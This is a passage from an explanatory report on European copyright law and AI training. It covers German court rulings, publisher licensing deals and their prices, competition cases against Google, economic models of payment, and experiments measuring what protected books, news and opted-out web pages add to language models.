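The rulings could conflict over copies of works that a model is trained on but does not memorise. Suppose a company stores the 800-word council article on a server in Frankfurt and trains a model on it, but the model cannot reproduce any of its wording. The Hamburg appeal court's reasoning suggests that the company may do this without paying if the newspaper has not opted out. The same probably follows from *GEMA v OpenAI*, because the model has not memorised the article. But under the broad passage in *GEMA v Suno*, the company might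 need permission if it could not prevent the model from memorising other works.

That broad version would be hard to apply because a developer has to decide whether to copy a work before training begins, when it can't know for certain what the finished model will retain. Judging each kind of copy separately avoids this difficulty and explains all three results. This approach would also leave most authors without a claim, because models rarely memorise their work.

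### The problem of proof

An author who sues a developer has to show that the developer used her work, but usually only the developer knows what it copied. This was easier for Kneschke because LAION publishes its dataset, with a link for every picture, and for GEMA because Suno accepted that its training data included the songs. French organisations of authors and publishers sued Meta in Paris in March 2025 after finding members' books in datasets that they said Meta had used.

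Without a public dataset or an admission, an author can often only prompt the model to see whether it reproduces her work. This method favours famous works, which models are more likely to memorise. GEMA still needed 176 attempts for one hit song, and a regional journalist might try for weeks and get nothing, even if her articles were in the training data.

Output that matches an article may not be evidence of training, because the system may have retrieved the article or the user may have supplied the wording. GEMA had typed in the lyrics of the six songs, so finding them in Suno's output would not have shown that Suno trained on them. The melody, harmony and rhythm were much better evidence because the prompts had not specified them. In *Like Company v Google*, the Advocate General saw no evidence that Gemini had trained on the publisher's articles, according to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten*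 (2026).

Courts can ease the problem by deciding which side has to prove a fact. The Munich court required Suno to show where it had obtained each song and whether the source had restricted copying. In Hamburg, Kneschke had to prove that the agency's objection was machine-readable in 2021. This difference may have more to do with who had the information than with principle. Suno knew where it had got its recordings, whereas Kneschke and LAION disagreed about a website both could examine and what software could do at the time. Neither approach helps an author who cannot show that her work was in the dataset, which is why the European Parliament has asked for a legal presumption of use.

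### What the claimants won

The German cases had produced these results by early December 2026:

| Case | Order | Money | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kneschke v LAION* | Claim dismissed | None | Before the Federal Court of Justice |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | Stop the infringement and disclose information about it | €4,620.70 in legal fees, plus damages of an amount not yet set | OpenAI has appealed |
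| *GEMA v Suno* | Stop the infringement and disclose its extent and the revenue from it | €5,049.70 in legal fees, plus damages for four of the six works, of an amount not yet set | Suno said it was considering one |

GEMA can enforce much of the *Suno* ruling before an appeal is over, but only if it provides security, for instance €150,000 for each of the four parts of the injunction. The security protects Suno if a higher court overturns the judgment.

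The disclosure orders may eventually lead to a price for using the works. German law allows a rightholder to calculate damages as the licence fee that reasonable parties would have agreed, and GEMA could use Suno's revenue figures to argue for a percentage of that revenue. But the amount would cover only the works in the case and only the period since July 2023.

Neither ruling requires the company to sign a licence. GEMA says in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that Suno had not responded to repeated requests to license the songs. The injunction strengthens GEMA's position in any negotiation. Suno cannot simply delete one song from a model's weights, so if the ruling stands it will have to withdraw the affected versions in Germany, train a replacement or pay for permission.

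Other developers can reduce their risk more cheaply by removing duplicates, leaving out the best-known songs and testing a model for memorised works before releasing it. Filters that block recognisable songs would help them argue fair use in an American case, but under the Munich court's reasoning, a memorised song in a model on a German server is still a copy, even if no user ever hears it. Moving the servers abroad would avoid that copy, but not liability for songs the company delivers to German users. A developer could take all these precautions and still train on a regional journalist's entire archive without paying her.

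## 2023 to 2026: licensing deals and bargaining power

In December 2023, the German publisher Axel Springer agreed to let OpenAI use its journalism for a fee. Many other large publishers have since signed deals with AI companies, even though no final ruling has established that developers generally need a licence for training. Most of the recent deals seem to give chatbots access to up-to-date news, and only some cover training.

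### What the deals cover

Axel Springer owns *Bild*, *Welt* and Politico. Its deal lets ChatGPT summarise articles, including ones behind a paywall, with links to the originals. OpenAI announced that it would also use the publisher's content to train its models. In March 2024, OpenAI reached similar agreements with *Le Monde* and with Prisa Media, the Spanish publisher of *El País*. Later announcements mostly mention only answers, as this selection from the tracker kept by the trade publication Press Gazette and from more recent announcements shows:

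| Deal | Date | Chatbot answers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| *Le Monde* and OpenAI | March 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Prisa Media and OpenAI | March 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| AFP and Mistral | January 2025 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Schibsted and OpenAI | February 2025 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| *Le Monde* and Perplexity | May 2025 | Yes | No |
| *Le Monde* and Meta | December 2025 | Yes | Not mentioned |
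| LVMH's media division and OpenAI | November 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Groupe Figaro and OpenAI | November 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned |

The contracts are confidential, so some may allow training even though the companies haven't said so. OpenAI's agreement with *Le Figaro*, for example, covers archives as well as current reporting, but OpenAI describes only summaries and excerpts with links. Mistral's agreement with AFP gives its chatbot the news agency's text stories in six languages. The Next Web (2025) called it Mistral's first content deal of this kind.

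Developers have good reasons to pay more readily for using articles in answers than for training on them. A developer that relies on Article 4 thinks it can already train for free on articles whose publishers have not opted out. It is not as confident that it can use articles for free in answers, which may repeat their wording. It also needs a steady supply of news, which training cannot provide. Some licences still cover training. Amazon's deals with *The New York Times* in 2025 and the British publisher Reach in 2026 both cover its AI models as well as its Alexa assistant.

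Some agreements are not AI licences. Google began paying *Der Spiegel*, *El País* and other publishers in December 2025 to test AI features in Google News, but Press Gazette reports that these are not licensing deals. Microsoft has signed a retroactive four-year licence with the French regional newspaper group Ouest-France under the press publishers' right, according to La Lettre's *Ouest-France noue un accord avec Microsoft sur les droits voisins* (2026).

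### What AI companies pay

Most European publishers keep their licensing prices secret. The best-known figure is for Axel Springer's deal with OpenAI, and reports of it differ. The Financial Times reported that the deal was worth "tens of millions of euros" a year, according to The Decoder's *Axel Springer and OpenAI license agreement* (2023). Bloomberg's *OpenAI to pay Axel Springer SE tens of millions*, by Cullen and Davalos, gives a similar sum for the whole three-year deal.

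OpenAI was willing to pay Axel Springer more for access to current news than for training on older content. The publisher receives a one-off payment for historical content used in training and a larger annual fee for current news, according to The Business Standard's *Global news publisher partners with OpenAI in landmark deal allowing news access*.

American deals give a rough idea of the range of payments. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly offered news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year to train on their content. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, reportedly got more than $250 million over five years, and later signed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. Amazon pays *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. At the low end, the British magazine publisher Future said its OpenAI deal was "not financially material".

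Newer deals often base payment on use. Amazon pays Reach according to how much it uses Reach's content, and the AI search company ProRata shares half of the revenue from an answer among the publishers whose work contributed to it. Usage payments suit retrieval, since the system can record which articles it fetches. They are harder to apply to training, because nobody can easily tell how much one article contributed to a model's weights.

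Publishers also get things other than money. LVMH's newspapers, which include *Le Parisien* and *Les Echos*, will receive OpenAI's tools for their staff. The companies did not disclose a price, according to Blick's *Les médias de LVMH signent un accord avec OpenAI* (2026). Links can also be valuable. Louis Dreyfus, the chief executive of *Le Monde*, says that readers who see its stories on ChatGPT subscribe 20 times more often than readers who see the same stories on Facebook (Brooker, *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive*, 2026). ChatGPT could still bring in few subscribers, though, if it shows the stories to far fewer people.

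### Collective licences for music

An AI company can in principle license millions of songs in one contract through a collecting society. One such society, GEMA, presented a licence for generative AI in September 2024. GEMA asks for 30% of the AI company's net income from the service, with a minimum payment, and for further payments when people use the generated music, for instance as background music in shops. A company with €10 million in net income from its music generator would owe €3 million, plus any payments for later use. An AI company that expects to win in court has little reason to accept GEMA's asking price.

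STIM, which represents songwriters, composers and music publishers in Sweden, launched its own AI licence in September 2025. The first company to sign was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets users create songs. STIM's licence covers training and combines fees with a share of revenue. It also requires companies to use attribution software, which estimates how much particular works influenced a generated song. If the estimates are reliable, STIM can direct money to the writers whose songs had the most influence. A developer could reasonably dispute the estimates, since a model's output normally reflects a very large number of works.

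### What reaches authors

*Le Monde* shares 25% of its revenue from the OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta deals with its staff journalists through a yearly bonus. Brooker reports that the newsroom has 570 staff. If they split that share equally, each would get about €440 per €1 million of AI revenue. Freelance journalists, whose articles chatbots can also use, would get nothing from a staff bonus.

Few publishers have announced what percentage of their licensing income goes to journalists. Under the CDSM Directive, journalists are entitled to an "appropriate share" of what a publisher earns from the press publishers' right, but a contract may combine this right with copyright, technical access and software. A journalist who does not know what the AI company paid for each part will have trouble calculating her share. Songwriters can check their share more easily because collecting societies distribute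 money under rules that members can read, although music publishers also take part of that money.

### How two sides arrive at a price

The wide range of prices is easier to understand with an example. All the figures in it are illustrative.

Suppose an AI developer wants to license a regional newspaper's archive. The archive would make the developer €100,000 better off than if it had to do without. Licensing it would cost the newspaper €20,000, perhaps because some readers would switch to the chatbot. Any price between those two amounts would benefit both sides. A standard prediction in economics, the Nash bargaining solution, is that equally strong negotiators split the gain equally, so the price is

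p = (V + C) / 2,

where V is the most the developer would pay and C is the least the newspaper would accept. Here, p = (100,000 + 20,000) / 2 = €60,000.

V and C depend on what would happen if the two sides failed to agree:

| Situation | V | C | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer cannot replace the archive | €100,000 | €20,000 | €60,000 |
| Other newspapers cover most of the same events | €30,000 | €20,000 | €25,000 |
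| The developer may copy the archive without a licence | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Other newspapers cover the events, and refusing would cost the newspaper €50,000 in search traffic | €30,000 | −€30,000 | €0 |

In the third case, a licence gives the developer nothing it doesn't already have, and the newspaper loses the same readers with or without a deal. A publisher that has not opted out is in this position if Article 4 covers training. In the last case, the newspaper loses €20,000 by agreeing and €50,000 by refusing, so it would be €30,000 better off licensing its work for free than refusing. Only a company that controls an important source of readers, such as a search engine, can put a newspaper in this position.

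In his opinion in *Like Company v Google*, Szpunar writes that publishers that can block chatbots and sue over recognisable answers have a "strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that a chatbot provider that loses one publisher can use another, while a publisher that blocks Google's crawler may disappear from the search engine that brings it most of its readers. Szpunar is right that chatbots need the press as a whole, but when each newspaper negotiates alone, the price depends on how much the provider needs that newspaper, which is usually much less than it needs the press as a whole.

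Publishers can gain a lot by negotiating together. Suppose ten newspapers cover the same region. Losing one would cost the developer €30,000, but losing all ten would cost it €1 million. If they refuse or agree as a group, V is €1 million and C is €200,000, so the price is €600,000, or €60,000 each. If they negotiated separately, each would get €25,000.

This helps explain why publishers are forming alliances. DPCMO, which represents Danish publishers, says OpenAI declined to negotiate seriously and then refused to take part in talks with a government-appointed mediator, so it announced in February 2026 that it was going to court. It argues that its members had no chance to opt out before the summer of 2023, when Denmark introduced the mining exception into national law. Also in February 2026, the BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, Sky News and the Telegraph Media Group launched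 SPUR, a coalition for common standards. AFP and *The New York Times* have since joined (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Common standards might make contracts cheaper, but they are not a joint refusal to sell, which could breach competition law if rival publishers organised it themselves.

### Why small rightholders and small developers miss out

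Negotiating costs money because someone has to find the owner, check that they hold the rights, draft a contract and deliver the files. Suppose this costs €10,000 per contract, whatever the size of the archive. A deal then makes sense only if the gain, V − C, is greater than €10,000. The newspaper with an irreplaceable archive still gets a deal because its gain is €80,000, but the newspaper with close competitors does not, since its €10,000 gain would only just cover the cost of the contract. A photographer whose pictures are worth €30 to the developer would not get a deal either.

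The same cost keeps out small developers. A start-up with one hundredth of a large company's users might gain only €1,000 from the irreplaceable archive, less than the contract would cost and less than the newspaper would accept. A developer that needed 2,000 such contracts would spend €20 million on paperwork alone. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning €10 billion a year, but more than the annual revenue of a start-up earning €15 million.

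A collective licence spreads the fixed cost. Suppose 10,000 photographers join one organisation and their pictures are worth €300,000 in total to a developer. One contract costs €10,000, and keeping records and paying members might cost another €5 per person, or €50,000. That leaves a gain of €240,000, so a deal is now possible. Even if the photographers received the entire gain, each would get only €24, because collective licensing lowers transaction costs per photographer but doesn't raise the value of each picture to the developer.

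Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that even a well-functioning licensing market could not cover most of the content used for training. It observes that the largest developers and the largest rightholders make deals with each other, leaving out smaller ones on both sides. The known deals largely fit this pattern, although Mistral and Perplexity are much smaller than Google, and Songfox is smaller still. Open Future uses the argument to support a collective payment, one of several levy designs the Commission received in 2026.

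### Google and the press

Competition authorities were examining Google's relationship with publishers before ChatGPT was released. When France introduced the press publishers' right in 2019, Google said it would stop showing extracts from newspapers unless they let it do so for free. Most agreed, since they could have lost readers without the extracts. In April 2020, the French competition authority found that Google had probably abused its dominant position and ordered it to negotiate in good faith. It fined Google €500 million in 2021 for failing to follow that order.

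The French competition authority fined Google again in March 2024, this time €250 million, for breaking commitments Google had made to end the case. The authority found that Google had trained Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, on publishers' content without telling them or the authority. Until Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, publishers also could not refuse this use without affecting how their content appeared in other Google services.

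The German authority investigated Google News Showcase, a programme that pays publishers for content in Google News. It closed the case in December 2022 after Google changed its contracts so that joining the programme would not make it harder for publishers to enforce their legal right to payment. The Spanish authority opened a case in March 2023 into whether Google had imposed unfair terms on news publishers and agencies. In October 2025, the UK's authority gave Google a special status that allows the authority to impose rules on the company's search business. Schrepel compared the work of these four authorities and the European Commission, and writes that none has found that publishers can bargain with Google in the way Szpunar assumes.

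On 9 December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. It is examining whether Google uses their articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode, which show AI-written answers in search results, without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse without losing search traffic. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train its models. If the Commission finds an infringement, it can fine Google up to 10% of the company's global annual revenue.

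In June 2026, the UK ordered Google to let publishers opt out of its AI search features, and the company introduced an opt-out worldwide on the same day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that a publisher can now opt out without losing its place in the ordinary search results. The European Commission asked publishers in a July questionnaire whether they planned to opt out.

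The opt-out removes the most direct penalty for refusing, but may not raise licence prices much. Google can still write an answer from other newspapers' articles and place it above the link to a newspaper that refused. That newspaper still loses clicks to the AI answer, and can no longer appear in it. Each publisher may therefore prefer to stay in, even if all of them would be better off refusing together.

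Blick reports that Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026 and that visits to news sites fell afterwards. In August, a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). Five publisher groups then sent evidence from the French launch to the Commission (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The timing suggests that AI Overviews reduced traffic, but Google's critics still need to show how much of the fall it caused, since news traffic changes for many other reasons.

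Even a victory for the publishers would not give them a general right to payment from every AI developer. Competition law can prevent a dominant company from using search to force down the price of news, but Mistral, for example, has no search engine it could use to pressure newspapers this way.

### Does payment slow innovation or sustain new work?

Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that the EU should reduce copyright protection for the inputs and outputs of generative AI. In his view, making developers pay for training data slows innovation and favours large firms that can afford licences. An additional model can learn from an article without using it up, so a price that keeps it out of the training data causes a loss without saving anything. In *The EU is still caught in an AI copyright bind*, Martens considers the AI Act's Code of Practice easy to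 follow on transparency and safety but difficult on copyright.

Martens also sees no need for copyright on what models produce. Bruegel's *Why should EU copyright protection be reduced* explains that AI makes producing new media almost as cheap as copying it, so piracy is no longer profitable. But cheap output also dilutes the market for authors' work.

The main argument against free training is that it could reduce the supply of new work. For example, an investigation might cost a newspaper €100 to produce and earn €120 from readers. If competition from AI cuts that income to €90, the newspaper will stop producing such investigations, and a payment of just over €10 would keep them going. If income falls only to €110, the newspaper will continue without payment, and a fee merely moves money from the developer to the publisher. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much income authors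 lose and whether payment would depend on producing more work, since a publisher paid for its old archive may not spend the money on new articles.

Some evidence suggests that authors respond when their work is made available for AI training. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert and colleagues (2024) studied the photo platform Unsplash, which had released a dataset of 25,000 images for commercial use, including AI development. Photographers whose pictures were in the dataset left the platform at a higher rate than others and uploaded new pictures more slowly. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. However, photographers share their pictures on Unsplash for free, so they may have been reacting to a loss of control rather than income. Some may also have kept taking photographs and published them elsewhere.

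*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Joshua Gans, 2024) uses a formal model to compare training with and without copyright protection. When a model is small enough for its developer to negotiate with the owners of the training data, protection makes society better off than no protection, because the two sides can agree on a price and authors can expect to share in the benefits of their work. For large models, whose developers would have to negotiate with too many owners, the result is ambiguous. Copyright leads these developers to leave out valuable works, but without it authors receive nothing and may produce less. The better rule depends on how much AI harms authors and how much their work improves the model, which researchers have only recently begun to measure. Gans finds that a rule similar to fair use, under which a court decides after training whether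 the developer is liable, can do better than either protection or no protection.

His result supports licensing more clearly for a start-up that needs one company's medical images than for a chatbot trained on billions of web pages. But deciding afterwards has drawbacks in Europe, because a newspaper would need years and a good lawyer to get paid, and investors would not know what a model would cost.

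*Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) extends the analysis over time, with a model in which people keep creating works and developers keep training on them. In this model, free training benefits everyone when data is already plentiful, but it can hurt authors and consumers when data is scarce. Both sides of the debate could therefore be right about different kinds of work, since AI companies already have plenty of old holiday photographs to train on but no articles about next year's council elections.

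The most relevant model for EU policy comes from the European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025). It includes the value of AI, the cost of creating works, and the change in the supply of new works after AI arrives. It also includes the costs of opting in and out, the cost of running a licensing system, and the effect of missing works on how representative the training data is. The study recommends a statutory licence, according to Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework*. Under this licence, developers could use works without asking each owner but would have to pay a fee.

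Paying authors a fee instead of letting them opt out avoids gaps in the training data and still gives authors a reason to produce new work. The fee is hard to set because it must replace the income authors lose without discouraging developers. Nobody can observe how many works people would have created without AI, so a calibrated model is more useful for understanding the trade-offs than for choosing the correct amount.

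### Data, location and new competitors

If developers don't have to pay for training data, they have reason to use everything that might improve their models. Yang and Zhang's analysis suggests that they could later face a shortage of new work in some fields. If they need individual licences, the bargaining example predicts that they will license a few large archives and fill the gaps with public-domain texts, openly licensed material and AI-generated data. A statutory licence that charges a fixed share of revenue would remove the reason to leave out small authors, because using another work would not increase the bill. A fee for each work would restore that reason.

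Martens's argument implies that a charge on copying in Europe would push developers to train elsewhere, which is plausible because copyright is territorial. If licences for training in Frankfurt cost €5 million and moving the project to Virginia costs €1 million, a developer saves €4 million by moving. A charge on sales in the EU would not create this incentive, though a company with few European customers might decide not to offer its model there. Gans's comparison of small and large models concerns whether the parties can negotiate, so it does not settle where developers would train.

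**Market entry.** Martens's concern about large firms is strongest when each owner has to agree separately, as with the 2,000 contracts. It is weaker for a collective licence with a percentage fee, under which a start-up with no revenue might initially pay nothing. Free training also favours companies with their own search engine, video platform or social network, because they have data that new competitors cannot collect from the open web, even if copyright permits copying it. If Europe required payment only for future training, established developers could keep the advantage of models they had already trained for free, while new competitors would have to pay from the start.

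## 2024 to 2026: how much protected content is worth to a model

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers told their government that they wanted compensation if AI developers trained on their works. The culture ministry asked Norway's National Library for data to help design a payment scheme. The library ran an experiment that was an early attempt to measure what protected books and newspapers add to a language model. Researchers elsewhere have since tested how well models perform when trained without such works, which affects how much a developer would pay for them.

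### Norwegian models with and without protected books

The library and two universities trained 17 models with 7 billion weights each (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, 2024). Their basic dataset contained 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, government reports and out-of-copyright books and newspapers. The extended dataset had 82 billion words, including protected books and newspapers used with rightholders' consent. The team trained one model from scratch on each dataset, for the same number of steps, and tested both on 28 tasks such as summarising, translating and answering questions in Norwegian. They also trained the basic model further on particular kinds of protected text.

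| Text added | Average change from the basic model |
|---|---|
| Full extended dataset, trained from scratch | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Training on fiction made the model's writing more varied, but few of the tasks rewarded variety. The researchers want better tests of creative writing. Novels might be worth much more to a company selling a story generator than they were on these tasks.

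Protected books and newspapers also don't account for all of the gains. They made up only about 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words, because the team also added foreign-language text to keep the languages in proportion. The models in the last four rows were trained for 10,000 more steps than the basic model. And the basic dataset already contained protected works, since most web pages are protected.

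The difference almost disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. The amount of text may matter more than its quality, in which case other text can replace the protected works. Or Mistral, which does not disclose its training data, may have already trained the model on similar material. In that case the protected works may be valuable, and the developer had already benefited from them.

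### Leaving out pages whose owners opted out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what a developer loses by respecting opt-outs. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of English-language educational web pages, and removed every page from sites whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the dataset by 8%. They then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with and without those pages.

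The model trained without the pages averaged 42.8 on ten standard tests, compared with 42.5 for the model trained with them. A gap that small is probably due to chance. When the researchers also removed everything from 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6.

News mattered so little partly because other websites republish it. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word passage with a *New York Times* page. After the researchers removed the sites that had opted out, 0.267% still did.

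Medical sites that had opted out made more difference than news sites. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without those medical sites. Including them raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on health and science claims. However, the medical sites supplied about ten times as much text as the news sites in the same experiment, so volume may explain part of the difference.

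These models were tiny by commercial standards, and small models retain few specific facts. On four-option questions about *New York Times* articles, where guessing would give 25%, the model trained with the opted-out pages got 28.9% right and the one trained without them got 27.5%. A larger model might have learned much more from the opted-out articles.

The experiment also leaves out some of the effect of opt-outs. FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, which skips sites that block its crawler, so neither model was trained on pages that Common Crawl was never allowed to copy. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that 4.78% of sampled Slovak sites missing from a Common Crawl list had opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on it.

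### Models built on open data

Other teams have tried to train models without unlicensed protected works. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, government documents, old books and code. They trained Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens of this text. Comma beat models of the same size and training length, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests.

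To isolate the effect of the data, the team also trained identical smaller models on different datasets. FineWeb, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages, gave the best results on most tests. The Common Pile gave the best results on scientific and academic knowledge but did much worse on everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that this is because it contains too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. If they are right, some of the protected text that is hardest to replace comes from people who have no publisher or collecting society to negotiate for them.

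The supply of open text is also limited. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a fair test of data quality, because Qwen3 had a much longer training run. But a developer trying to match that run would soon exhaust the Common Pile. A version of Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens already had to go through some sources up to 16 times.

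Common Corpus is a multilingual alternative with about 2 trillion tokens. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights. The model almost equalled Google's similarly sized Gemma 3 on grammar, scoring 0.797 against 0.799. On two tests of common-sense reasoning it scored 0.526 and 0.541, while Gemma scored about 0.59 on both. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 0.5. The team acknowledges that Common Corpus is currently only large enough for small models.

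Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, is much larger. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. They applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to pages crawled as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of the rest. They also used Goldfish loss, which leaves a random selection of tokens out of the loss calculation so that the model does not learn whole passages. This strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages that the model was trained on 128 times.

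The team reports that Apertus rivals some models whose developers publish only the weights. It did not train a second 70-billion-weight model with the opted-out pages, so nobody knows what those pages would have added. Apertus does not show that a developer can manage without protected works, because it relies heavily on FineWeb. Kandpal and colleagues point out that FineWeb's open licence covers the collection, not the individual pages. Most of those pages' authors have not opted out.

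The October 2026 version adds images and audio. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) found that applying opt-outs removed about 2% of a large set of web pages with images. Keeping only sites covered by their database of robots.txt files would have removed 96%, mostly because of gaps in the database. The team could not apply website opt-outs to some image datasets because the records gave only the image file's address, not the page it appeared on. Xu and colleagues say that fully open models still trail those whose developers release the weights but not the data.

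### What one Swedish news archive adds

Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Reading the News*, tested whether one publisher's archive could improve a model that had already finished its general training. Borggren works for the publisher, Bonnier News. After cleaning, the archive contained 14.6 million Swedish articles, or 8.5 billion tokens. The researchers added it to Ministral 3 8B, a newer model from Mistral, with these results for their best version without further adjustments:

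| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Six journalism tasks, average | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| General-knowledge quiz, one of the six | 60.1 | 71.4 |
| Facts about Sweden | 20.6 | 42.2 |
| General Swedish tests, average | 58.7 | 57.4 |

The archive roughly doubled the score on Swedish facts. This fits Fan and colleagues' results if English-language news is easy to replace and detailed knowledge of a small country is not. The gains also depended on the other training data. In trials with a smaller model, training on news alone lowered the journalism average from 39.7 to 37.0, while mixing the news with code and general English and Swedish text raised it to 41.5. The researchers did not train a model on the added text without the news, so they cannot say exactly how much the archive contributed.

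The study also independently tested the first 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, which averaged 48.7 on the general Swedish tests. Ministral averaged ten points more before it was trained on Bonnier's articles. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to the opt-outs.

### Measuring one source's share

The most direct way to value a source is to remove it, train the model again and compare the scores. Fan and colleagues did this for all the opted-out pages together. This method would not work for the 800-word council article, because a second training run costs as much as the first and the effect of one article would be too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

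Influence estimates avoid retraining. A training step on the article changes the weights to lower the loss on that article, and software can estimate whether the same change lowers the loss on a test question. In the simplest version,

change in test loss ≈ −η × (g_test · g_article),

where η is the step size and each g is a list of slopes, one for each weight. The dot means multiplying the matching slopes and adding up the results. For a model with two weights, suppose the slopes are (2, 1) for the article and (3, −1) for the question. The sum is 5, so with η = 0.01 the loss on the question falls by about 0.05. Fan and colleagues warn that such methods can be inaccurate, because a lower loss does not reliably mean better answers.

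Measuring a source's value by removing it from the training data gives misleading results when sources overlap. In the Norwegian experiment, non-fiction books alone produced a gain of 3.22%, but adding them to newspapers raised the gain only from 6.37% to 6.52%. Removing the books from the combined set would therefore make them seem almost worthless.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, deals with this by averaging what a source adds over every order in which the developer could have obtained the sources:

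φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

In this formula, n is the number of sources, v is the value of a set of sources, and S is the set already present when source i arrives. The sum covers all n! orders in which the sources can arrive.

Suppose two newspapers and a medical journal are together worth €100,000 to a developer. Either newspaper alone is worth €60,000, but both together are worth only €70,000 because they cover the same events. The journal adds €30,000 to any combination.

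| Order of arrival | Newspaper A adds | Newspaper B adds | Journal adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, journal | €60,000 | €10,000 | €30,000 |
| A, journal, B | €60,000 | €10,000 | €30,000 |
| B, A, journal | €10,000 | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| B, journal, A | €10,000 | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| Journal, A, B | €60,000 | €10,000 | €30,000 |
| Journal, B, A | €10,000 | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **€35,000** | **€35,000** | **€30,000** |

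The Shapley values add up to the full €100,000. The removal method would credit each newspaper with €10,000 and the journal with €30,000, leaving half of the total unassigned.

However, publishers could manipulate payments based on Shapley values. If newspaper A republished all its articles on a second website and the developer counted the two sites separately, A's total would rise from €35,000 to about €43,300.

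The computing required is a bigger obstacle. An exact calculation needs a trained model for every possible combination of sources, including the empty one, which means eight models for three sources and more than a million for twenty. One of the Norwegian models trained from scratch took about 50,000 hours of processor time, so valuing 20 publishers this way would take over 50 billion hours. For a million works, the number of combinations has more than 300,000 digits. Researchers can sample some of the orders or treat a whole publisher as one source, but sampling still requires many training runs, and grouping does not show how to divide the money among a publisher's journalists.

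### Average and marginal value

The average value of a work is the value of the whole class divided by the number of works in it. Its marginal value is what the developer would lose without that one work. The two can be very different. In Norway, newspapers as a class raised the scores by about 6%. After seeing the results, some rightholders disputed the agreements covering their newspapers, so the team trained new models without about 1 billion words from those papers. The new models performed as well as the old ones.

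Images seem to have diminishing returns too. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment that first trained a model on up to 57 billion tokens of uncaptioned pictures. This raised its score on one test of image understanding from 0.50 to 0.54, and the gains flattened as the number of pictures grew.

Suppose that n similar publishers are together worth €10 million × log₁₀(1 + n) to a developer. This formula is only an illustration, but it has the same flattening shape. A thousand publishers are then worth about €30 million, or €30,000 each on average. These are the developer's losses if some of them opt out:

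| Publishers that opt out | Loss to the developer |
|---|---|
| 1 | €4,300 |
| 100 | €460,000 |
| 500 | €3 million |
| 900 | €10 million |
| All 1,000 | €30 million |

A publisher negotiating alone can charge at most the marginal value of its works, which is €4,300 in this example. If all 1,000 publishers negotiated separately, they would receive at most €4.3 million for content worth €30 million. The low price of a single licence is therefore poor evidence that the works are worth little collectively.

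A collective payment can reflect the value of the whole class to a developer, but EU law bases fair compensation on harm to authors. For example, novelists' books lowered the Norwegian scores, so a scheme that paid only for measured improvement would give novelists nothing, even if AI-written novels took many of their readers.

Respecting today's opt-outs seems to lower a model's benchmark score by a fraction of a point at most, so developers have little reason to pay for most of the excluded pages. Publishers of medical research or of news in a small language may be exceptions, because their content is harder to replace. If most publishers opted out, developers would have more to gain from buying licences, but also from ignoring the opt-outs if they could do so undetected.

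## July 2025 to March 2026: the European Parliament asks for payment

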